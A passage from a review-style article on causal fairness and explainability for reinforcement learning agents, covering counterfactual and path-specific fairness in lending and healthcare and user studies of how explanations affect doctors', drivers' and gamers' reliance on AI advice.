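If the two groups are the same size, half of all customers live in the favoured neighbourhood and the average bonus is $250. Relative to that average, the neighbourhood's Shapley value is +$250 for everyone who lives there and −$250 for everyone else. The customer's group correctly gets no score because it isn't an input.

Attribution can find this bias if the auditor knows each customer's group and averages these scores by group. The average is +$150 for group A and −$150 for group B, which recovers the $300 gap and shows that it comes from the neighbourhood.

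But attribution starts at the policy's inputs, while a causal graph can also include what causes those inputs. Suppose living in the favoured neighbourhood also led to better-paid jobs. Attribution would assign the resulting increase in the limit to income, which looks like a legitimate reason, whereas a graph with an arrow from neighbourhood to income would trace the increase back to where people live. The graph can also help predict whether a repair would work. For example, if the lender removed neighbourhood from the inputs, where people live would still affect the limit through income.

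### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a test for individual decisions. A decision $D$ about a person with features $x$ and group $g$ is counterfactually fair if, for every other group $g'$ and every possible decision $d$,

$$P(D_{G \leftarrow g}(U) = d \mid x, g) = P(D_{G \leftarrow g'}(U) = d \mid x, g)$$

$U$ again stands for the person's background factors, which abduction infers. Changing the person's group must leave the chance of each decision the same.

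The neighbourhood policy fails this test. If group membership influences where people live and nothing else distorts the relation, a member of group B who lives outside the favoured neighbourhood would have lived in it as a member of group A with a probability of between 75 and 100 per cent. This is a range for the same reason as it was for the patient who died on treatment A: nobody can observe the same person in both cases. The expected loss is therefore between $375 and $500.

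Hiding people's group, such as their race, from a policy can even make it unfair. In an example from Kusner et al., an insurer can't observe how aggressively people drive, but aggressive drivers tend to choose red cars. People of one race also like red cars, although they have no more accidents than anyone else. Suppose a driver's taste for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 2 points if they belong to that race. If the insurer sets prices by taste alone, it overcharges drivers of that race for the extra 2 points. If it also knows each driver's race, it can subtract those points and charge only for aggressiveness.

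The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only factors that group membership doesn't affect. That can leave very little to base a decision on, and critics have questioned whether the definition is worth using. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that every counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity, the much simpler requirement that groups receive each decision at equal rates. Rosenblatt also argues that a trivial change makes any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair.

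*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the claim that the two criteria are equivalent. For example, a lender that approves the richer half of group A and the poorer half of group B approves both groups at the same rate, but if group doesn't affect income, changing any customer's group would reverse the lender's decision about them. Rosenblatt partly answers this by adding a rule that algorithms should preserve the order of individuals within each group. Like counterfactual fairness, that rule would exclude this lender, but it doesn't require a causal graph.

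A more serious objection is that enforcing causal fairness can make a policy's results worse. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) proves that when a college admissions policy must satisfy one of the common causal definitions of fairness, another policy would almost always produce both more graduates and a more diverse class. One prominent definition even requires admitting all applicants with the same probability, whatever their qualifications. Someone who also cares how a college reaches its decisions might still accept worse results. But the proof is a good reason to use path-specific effects to diagnose a policy before deciding whether to force any of them to zero.

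### Who decides which routes are fair

Path-specific fairness forbids a protected attribute, such as race, from influencing a decision through some causal paths but allows others. In the admissions example from Nilforoshan et al., race affects educational opportunity, which affects both applicants' preparation and their test scores. A college might accept the influence of race through preparation but reject any influence that reaches the test score without changing preparation, such as the effect of paid test coaching.

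No calculation can determine which variables make an effect acceptable. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that "resolving" variables, which do, and "proxy" variables, which don't, differ only in how the user has labelled them. A lender could therefore reduce measured discrimination from $300 to zero by relabelling the neighbourhood from proxy to resolving. The lender would have a reason to do so if residents default less often than other people with the same income, but that reason would be weaker if they default less because banks have always offered them better terms.

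The law settles some of these questions, such as by forbidding lenders to use race. For the rest, a lender could publish the size of the effect along each route and let a regulator or court judge which routes are acceptable. In healthcare, Zhao notes that equal actions, equal opportunity, equal benefit and equal health outcomes imply different policies, especially when resources are scarce. Zhao wants researchers to state which of these they have chosen.

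### Fair treatment over many weeks

When an agent makes repeated decisions, a person's group can affect their current state through earlier states and actions. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends the definition by requiring the equation above to hold at every step. The extended definition keeps past actions as they were, because nobody can undo them. So if a patient got worse because an earlier policy unfairly denied them help, the new policy can count as fair without making up for it.

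The method changes the training data but not the learning algorithm. For each patient and week, a program estimates what the state would have been in every group, and gives the policy the whole list. Suppose the expected pain score is 4 in one group and 5 in the other. A patient in the lower-scoring group who reports 6 is 2 points above expectation, so the program estimates 7 for the other group and the policy receives the pair (6, 7). A patient in the higher-scoring group who reports 7 produces the same pair, so the policy must treat the two patients alike. The program also replaces each reward with an average over the groups.

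One study used causal questions to look for bias in PowerED, a trial of support for patients at risk of harm from opioid painkillers. Each week for 12 weeks, a reinforcement learning agent used patients' pain reports to choose between a short recorded call, a longer recorded call, and 20 minutes with a counsellor. Research suggests that Hispanic Americans report fewer pain conditions despite being more sensitive to pain, so an agent might give them less time with counsellors. The data cover 207 patients and avoid the confounding found in most medical records, because the agent chose the calls using only recorded information.

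The method assumes that a patient's deviation from the group's average would be the same size in any group. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, relax this by matching ranks instead, so that a patient in the top tenth of one group is assigned the score of someone in the top tenth of the other. Their comparison on the same trial shows how many decisions would change if a patient's group changed:

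| Policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the group | 45% | 46% | 66% | 35% |
| Leaves the group out | 17% | 17% | 6% | 13% |
| Method of Wang's group | 14% | 18% | 7% | 10% |
| Rank matching | 11% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

Leaving the group out removed most of the unfairness, and for sex it worked slightly better than either correction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may be unrelated to the pain scores, in which case a correction only adds estimation error. The percentages are estimates from the team's own rank-matching procedure, which may favour their method.

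Both teams also estimated how well each policy would have reduced opioid risk. Making a policy fairer appeared to weaken this effect hardly at all, but choosing calls at random also came within about 1 per cent of the best policy. This trial is therefore a poor guide to how much fairness would reduce the benefit where the choice of treatment matters more. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, fairer policies generally earned less reward.

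### Lending that changes who can repay

A loan can change a borrower's later creditworthiness, so a lender that treats two groups equally today can still cause their creditworthiness to diverge. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) measures long-term fairness by how much each group's qualifications, such as credit scores, improve over time. It divides the gap in improvement between the groups into three parts by comparing the lender's policy with hypothetical ones, including one that never lends.

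Suppose group A's average score rises by 30 points and group B's by 10. If the scores would have risen by 8 and 3 points without any loans, then 5 points of the 20-point gap come from the environment and 15 from the policy. Part of the 15 is the immediate effect of each loan. The rest is delayed, because earlier loans have moved people to scores from which they gain more or less later. (These numbers are invented.)

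Lear and Zhang trained agents in a simulated loan market, with repayment rates based on data from the lenders Home Credit and Lending Club. Agents penalized for unequal gains produced smaller gaps in those gains than three existing methods did. Training changed the immediate part of the gap more than the delayed part, so a lender that checks only the immediate effect of each new loan could overlook the delayed part, which is harder to correct.

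Real lenders also never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. One common standard, equality of opportunity, requires equal approval rates across groups among people who would repay. A lender that checks this only among approved customers will always find no gap between groups, because everyone it checks was approved.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a model to predict whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Its algorithm also rewards the policy for keeping approved and rejected applicants similar enough for those predictions to be reliable, which means approving some riskier people. In a simulated loan market, the algorithm's gap in approval rates was 0.03, compared with 0.30 to 0.41 for four methods that used data only from approved customers. An agent with access to the hidden repayments had a gap of 0.05.

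The simulated lender earned roughly 60 per cent less under the new algorithm than under the four other methods. It started with 1,000 units of money and ended with 1,246, compared with about 1,625 to 1,630 under the others. Some borrowers were also worse off, because each default lowered the borrower's credit score. In a simulation of school admissions, no algorithm reached the researchers' fairness target.

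### Can race or sex be a cause?

Some scholars deny that it makes sense to change a person's race or sex in a causal model. One reason they give is that nobody can manipulate race the way a doctor manipulates a dose. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) describes how Pearl's school replies that a cause need not be something people can change. For example, the moon's gravity causes the tides, though nobody can move the moon.

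Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu raise a deeper objection: race is partly made up of the social facts that a model would hold fixed. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an applicant who attended Howard University, a historically Black institution. If we change the applicant's race to white and keep the university, the university no longer has the same social meaning. We have changed more than one thing, so we can't isolate the effect of race.

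Many researchers avoid the problem by studying signals of race. In one experiment, employers received CVs with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names got 50 per cent more callbacks. Mossé and colleagues think race itself can still be a cause, at a higher level of description. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object because it is red, even though nobody can make an object red without giving it a particular shade. In the same way, changing race means changing some of the facts that constitute it, and the researcher must state which ones.

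*Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) argues that an effect of race need not hold everything else equal. A study could compare a prosecutor's response to a Black and a white suspect arrested in the same place, or in places typical of each group. Both comparisons are causal, but they answer different questions. Leavitt's reanalysis of an election experiment found that Hispanic voters favoured a Hispanic candidate when the candidates' other traits varied in the typical way, but showed no detectable preference when those traits were equal.

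Leavitt's distinction fits the credit example well. The effect on the limit is zero between members of the two groups who live in the same neighbourhood, and $300 between members who live in the neighbourhoods typical of their groups. An auditor can find both numbers by running the policy on suitable applications, without claiming that anyone's race could have been different. The dispute matters much more for counterfactual fairness, which depends on where a particular customer would have lived if they had belonged to the other group.

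### Missing groups and uncertain graphs

An auditor can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them, and both methods tested on PowerED need each patient's group even after training. Lenders often don't have this information, and guessing it from an address can give a badly wrong answer. If an auditor assumed that everyone in the favoured neighbourhood belonged to group A and everyone else to group B, the estimated gap would be $500 instead of $300.

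The causal graph may also be wrong in ways that the data can't reveal. Records of who lives where fit equally well whether group membership influences the choice of neighbourhood or family history influences both. Selection is another difficulty, because the two groups' incomes might be equal only among the lender's customers if poorer members of group B expected a refusal and never applied. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) leaves race out of its analysis of selection, on the grounds that race should not be assumed to be free of hidden confounding at any stage.

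*Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (2024) offers a method for when only some of the graph's arrows are known. A simpler precaution is to repeat the analysis with every graph that experts find plausible and report the range of results. An auditor can check the policy's own part of the graph directly, by rerunning the policy to confirm that the neighbourhood adds exactly $500.

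### One decision or many

A single decision can prove, without statistics, that a policy uses the group directly, if changing only the group on a customer's application changes the limit. An explanation can also identify the neighbourhood as a cause, which might lead a suspicious customer to ask who lives there. But the policy treats every resident of a neighbourhood alike, so no single explanation can show that the bonus goes mostly to group A. Delayed effects are even harder to see because they appear only when someone follows many borrowers over time.

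Comparing averages across many customers reveals the $300 gap but misses the lender that offset it. An auditor can catch both by applying the single-case test to a large sample. The auditor reruns each decision with a different group, then with a different neighbourhood, and averages the changes for each group. For the lender with the offset, changing the group from A to B would raise every limit by $300, even though the two groups' average limits are equal.

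## What explanations do for doctors, drivers and other users

A doctor at the bedside has a few minutes to judge one recommendation for one patient, and can't rerun the policy on thousands of altered cases as an auditor can. An explanation helps that doctor if it makes them more likely to follow good advice and refuse bad advice. Few studies measure this directly. Most ask people whether they liked the explanation, understand the agent better or trust it more, and an explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

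### Liking, understanding, trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure how much people like an explanation by asking for ratings. Ratings can also measure understanding, but asking people to predict what the agent will do next is a stricter test. Researchers mostly have to ask people about trust, because it is an attitude, but they can observe reliance, which is whether someone does what the agent recommends. In a randomised study of 70 people, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) sets out separate hypotheses about satisfaction, trust, mental effort and finding the cause of an agent's failure.

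People's reliance on an agent is calibrated, or appropriate, if they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. An explanation can improve people's decisions without improving their calibration. Suppose, for example, that an agent gives 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and that anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision instead.

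| | No explanation | Explanation that only persuades | Explanation that informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 56 | 68 | 68 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 14 | 17 | 6 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 62 | 71 | 82 |

With the persuasive explanation, people accept 85 per cent of the agent's recommendations instead of 70 per cent, whether the recommendations are right or wrong. They make more correct decisions only because the agent is usually right. If 40 of the 100 recommendations were right, the same explanation would lower the number of correct decisions from 46 to 43.

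*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, lists two scores that separate these effects. Both require people to decide before and after seeing the advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of people who switch to the right answer when they were wrong and the agent was right. Relative self-reliance is the share who keep their right answer when the agent was wrong. The review also lists 16 studies that recruited crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and only one that recruited users.

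### Doctors and dangerous doses

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and a vasopressor for the next hour. A screen then showed an AI recommendation, and the doctor could change the prescription.

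The researchers had written the six recommendations themselves. Four were safe, and two were unsafe because the dose of one or both drugs was far too high or too low. The doctors believed the advice came from a system that had done well on past records but had never been tried in real care. The screen also showed four explanations suited to reinforcement learning: how far the recommended action's Q-value exceeded those of the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important inputs, and the three most influential training cases.

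The doctors were asked whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe ones (63 of 76) and 29 per cent of the safe ones (44 of 152), so 13 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead. The study's abstract gives 92 per cent for unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion. If every such request had led to a refusal, six unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead.

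These results are reassuring about doctors but are weak evidence about the effect of explanations, because every trial included them and there was no comparison group. The unsafe doses were also extreme, and a specialist may reject such doses without an explanation. A dose that was wrong by a third would be a harder test. The 29 per cent is also an uncertain measure of under-reliance, because nobody knows the best dose in sepsis and the doctors' own first prescriptions varied widely.

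A doctor can also refuse advice and still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured influence as

$$\frac{\text{final dose} - \text{first dose}}{\text{recommended dose} - \text{first dose}}$$

which is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it. This score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, probably because the unsafe doses were further from what the doctors had chosen. A machine that only counts refusals would miss this effect. The nurse had less influence. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind, and persuaded only two, both junior, to let the unsafe dose go ahead.

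### Where the doctors looked

Half of the doctors also provided usable eye-tracking data. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analyses these data separately. The doctors' gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. It settled on the explanations an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, a difference that was not statistically significant. If explanations help doctors catch errors, one might expect a clearer difference.

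Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not appear to protect doctors from unsafe advice. But 94 is a quarter more than 75, and they acknowledge that 19 doctors were too few to detect a difference reliably, so doctors may have paid noticeably more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

There is better reason to doubt the doctors' own ratings. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but their ratings didn't correlate with how much they looked at each one. The influential training cases scored only 1.4, yet they drew 6.1 times as much attention as chance would predict for their size on the screen, more than any other explanation. The list of important inputs drew 3.3 times as much. Perhaps doctors looked at the training cases so much because they were confusing. Doctors can look at an explanation without using it, and a rating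 doesn't establish that they did either. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* makes a similar criticism of research on medical AI, where self-reported trust and final decisions can't show whether people went back to the original evidence.

### Predicting an agent's next move

Causal explanations have done best in tests where people predict an agent's actions. Madumal and colleagues had four groups of 30 crowd workers watch an agent play StarCraft II and then predict its next action in eight new clips. Participants scored 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong prediction, so answering "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16.

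| Explanation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Names a variable that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal chain, with detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Causal chain | 10.90 |

People made significantly better predictions with the plain causal chain than with no explanation or with one that named a variable. The same was not true of the detailed version, which suggests that the extra detail didn't help. People also rated the plain chain higher than the explanation that named a variable for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction. They did not rate it significantly higher for helping them understand, even though their predictions had improved.

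In Madumal and colleagues' study, trust did not improve significantly on any of four scales: confidence in the agent, predictability, reliability and safety. They suggest that trust may need more interaction, or that their agent was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the agent was untrustworthy, the explanations worked well, because understanding a mediocre agent shouldn't make people trust it more. Researchers therefore need to compare trust ratings with how good the agent is to tell whether explanations succeeded.

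*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* tested explanations that also name a later action that the current one makes possible. Each of 90 people saw three scenarios, each with a different type of explanation. The table shows how often they answered correctly.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal chain | With later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking an enemy base | 38% | about 50% | 60% |
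| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building something together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Explanations that named the agent's later action were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than the causal chain only in the joint task. In that task, people chose their own next move instead of predicting the agent's. Naming what the agent is preparing for may almost amount to a hint about how to help, which could account for much of the gain. Such a hint would be valuable to a nurse working alongside a dosing agent, but a gain from hints is weaker evidence that people understood the policy. The study did not measure trust.

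Predicting an agent's actions is also only part of what a doctor needs. A doctor could correctly predict that an agent will recommend a high dose and still not know whether to give it. Neither StarCraft study tested whether people would reject wrong advice.

### Passengers and drivers

Nashed and colleagues ran two online studies of about 200 people each, using short clips of a simulated car on a highway. In the first, people watched three clips and ranked seven explanations of each by how well they would help someone understand the car. MeanRESP produced four of these explanations, based on state factors, rewards, transition probabilities, and future states and their values. The other three came from older methods that don't test for causes, and were based on state factors, rewards and transition probabilities.

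For all three, people preferred MeanRESP's explanation to the one from the older method. They also preferred explanations based on state factors to those based on rewards or transition probabilities. Explanations from the older state-factor method ranked at least as high as MeanRESP's explanations about rewards and transition probabilities, so the kind of fact cited mattered to these viewers, as well as whether it was a cause.

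People may instead have preferred the causal explanations because they were more complete. In one example, the older method gave only one reason for a move to the right, which was that the car was in the left lane. MeanRESP's explanation also included that the car would otherwise have hit something in two seconds and that the right lane was empty. This explanation is better, but it is also longer. An experiment could test whether people preferred causes or just more reasons by giving the older method's explanation three reasons too, one or two of which had no effect on the car.

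The second study tested whether people's role in the car affects how they respond to explanations. Half of the participants imagined being passengers with no control, and the other half imagined being drivers who could press a key to ask to take over. After each clip, they saw one explanation generated by MeanRESP and rated how it affected their trust and understanding and whether it had been necessary. The two groups' ratings differed significantly only for explanations about future states and their values (for reward-based explanations, p = 0.06). Nashed and colleagues wonder whether mentioning future states makes a car seem more like an agent with intentions, which might matter more to someone who has to decide whether to take over. Age, gender and how often people drove made no detectable difference.

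Most people somewhat agreed that the explanations increased their trust and understanding. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.68, so an explanation that improved understanding usually improved trust too, but often by a different amount. These ratings are self-reported, and the study did not measure whether the "drivers" would have taken over at the right moments. Nashed and colleagues suggest that reliance may be better to study than trust, because a robot has no motives of its own and its success depends only on its competence.

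The safety driver in CW-Net grew more cautious about a car that stopped for cyclists. This distrust was appropriate because the planner itself could not detect cyclists.

### Which explanations clinicians prefer

Clinicians don't favour counterfactual explanations. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians five patients whom a neural network had rated as likely to die or need intensive care within a day. For each patient, the clinicians saw three explanations in random order. An attribution explanation scored the most important measurements. A counterfactual replaced a few measurements with another patient's values, so that the predicted risk fell below a threshold. A rule listed conditions that were enough to keep the risk high.

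The clinicians rated their agreement with statements about each explanation on a scale from −2 to +2. The table also shows how many changes they then made to their own list of the five most important signs of danger.

| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
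| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the list of signs | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attribution scored best on every measure, by margins that were small but statistically significant after adjustment. Brown and colleagues recommend making it the main type of explanation. But the counterfactuals they tested were of limited use to a clinician, who already knows that a patient with a slower heart rate and higher blood pressure would be in less danger and can't tell from this what to do. A counterfactual about an action, such as waiting an hour, might be more useful. The attribution charts also contained more measurements than the counterfactuals (five to seven, compared with three to five).

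The network predicted risk but did not recommend treatment. All five patients had been chosen because they were at high risk, so the clinicians never had to notice a false alarm. An explanation that changes which signs a doctor considers important helps when the model is right and does harm when it is wrong. Brown and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations led to worse decisions when the prediction was incorrect.

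### When two explanations disagree

Different methods can give different reasons for the same output, as MeanRESP and Shapley values often do. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about such differences in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. The clinicians saw correct warnings that a patient was getting worse, each with two explanations. For one patient, the main factor in the first explanation was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but the second explanation didn't mention that sign. For another patient, both explanations included the sign that later set off the alarm but ranked it differently.

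Conflicting reasons did not worry the clinicians much, provided the warning was correct. A clinician who receives a warning will examine the patient whatever reasons the software gives. Their attitude makes sense for an alarm but probably not for a dosing agent, whose recommendation someone may carry out without a further examination. One senior doctor in the study would trust such a tool to list which patients to see first, but not to choose drugs or doses. The interviews used only correct warnings, so the study can't show whether conflicting reasons would have helped anyone to recognise a false one.

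Twelve of the 14 clinicians said they trust a tool more when it agrees with their own thinking. This is reasonable up to a point, but it would also make them likely to accept a plausible explanation that is wrong about the agent, and slow to accept a good recommendation that departs from usual practice. Such recommendations are the main reason for using reinforcement learning in sepsis.

*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) reports a more conditional kind of trust among psychologists at a Danish online clinic. They first tried to make sense of the model's suggestions, then considered what could go wrong, and only then decided when to rely on it. They were willing to use it to screen patients before an interview, as long as it flagged any risk of suicide. Seeing the evidence for and against each suggestion, and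 how uncertain the model was, helped them.

### Trust that the agent has not earned

Developers often justify explanations by saying they create trust. The evidence is mixed, even where trust is the only thing measured. Clinicians in Brown's study and viewers in Nashed's reported a modest increase in trust, while StarCraft viewers in Madumal's showed no significant increase. Kelly and colleagues cite one review that also found mixed effects on clinicians, and another that argues trust should be appropriate rather than as high as possible.

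Experiments with wrong advice are more informative, though the following three did not involve reinforcement learning agents. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and crowd workers made decisions about teaching. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion chose the wrong answer significantly more often than people who had no AI, whether the suggestion came as a label alone, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. Tutors generally resisted wrong suggestions better than crowd workers, but the two groups did not differ significantly when the explanation was written reasoning alone.

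By contrast, *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that explanations improved people's performance, understanding and trust when they worked with a program that uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next. The explanations did not make the task more demanding, and the study found no evidence of over-reliance. One possible reason for the difference is that people who try out settings can see how well they work, whereas a tutor or doctor may not learn for a long time whether the advice was wrong.

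Showing users how confident the AI is may help more than giving them written explanations. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying the AI's confidence produced a significant improvement in calibration, while written explanations produced only a small, non-significant one. This benefit depends on the confidence being accurate, which it may not be if the agent learned from confounded records.

On this evidence, explanations can help people predict an agent and sometimes raise trust, but there is little reason to think they reliably help people catch its mistakes. If a hospital adopts explanations to make doctors trust an agent, the doctors may trust it more and give harmful doses more often.

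### An experiment that could decide

To find out whether explanations inform people or only persuade them, researchers would need to vary independently whether advice is explained and whether it is correct. Doctors would record a decision, see a recommendation, and decide again. A random half of the recommendations would come with an explanation, and some in each half would be wrong in ways that a specialist could miss. With explanations, doctors will follow more of the right advice, less of the wrong advice, or both if the explanations inform them, but more of both right and wrong advice if the explanations only persuade them.

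A third group of doctors should receive plausible but false explanations of the agent. If they do as well as the doctors who receive faithful explanations, then faithfulness has no benefit in patient care, although it would still matter to an engineer or a court. A fourth group could see only the agent's confidence.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose that doctors let 17 per cent of unsafe recommendations through without an explanation, the same share as in the simulated ward, and that a good explanation would halve this. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 240 unsafe decisions with explanations and 240 without. Festor and colleagues had 76 unsafe decisions in total. If each doctor saw two unsafe cases, an experiment with only two groups would need about 240 doctors, and somewhat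 more because decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike. Recruiting that many doctors would be easier for an online study than for a simulated ward, but the online study would be less realistic.

### Loan officers, traders and borrowers

None of these studies tested people in finance, and the results may not apply there. A loan officer who can overrule an agent is in a similar position to a doctor, and the same experiment would work. But loan officers never find out whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid, so they can't learn from experience that an agent is too strict. A trader sees the result of every trade, but can't tell much from one profit or loss about whether the advice was good.

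An explanation is useful to a refused borrower if it helps them find a mistake in their record or succeed next time. Calibrated reliance doesn't measure this, because the borrower has no advice to follow. Researchers could instead give volunteers refused applications, some with a planted error such as a paid debt listed as outstanding. They could randomly assign each volunteer either a list of principal reasons for the refusal or a counterfactual, then count how many volunteers find the error and how many applications the lender's policy approves with the volunteers' proposed changes.
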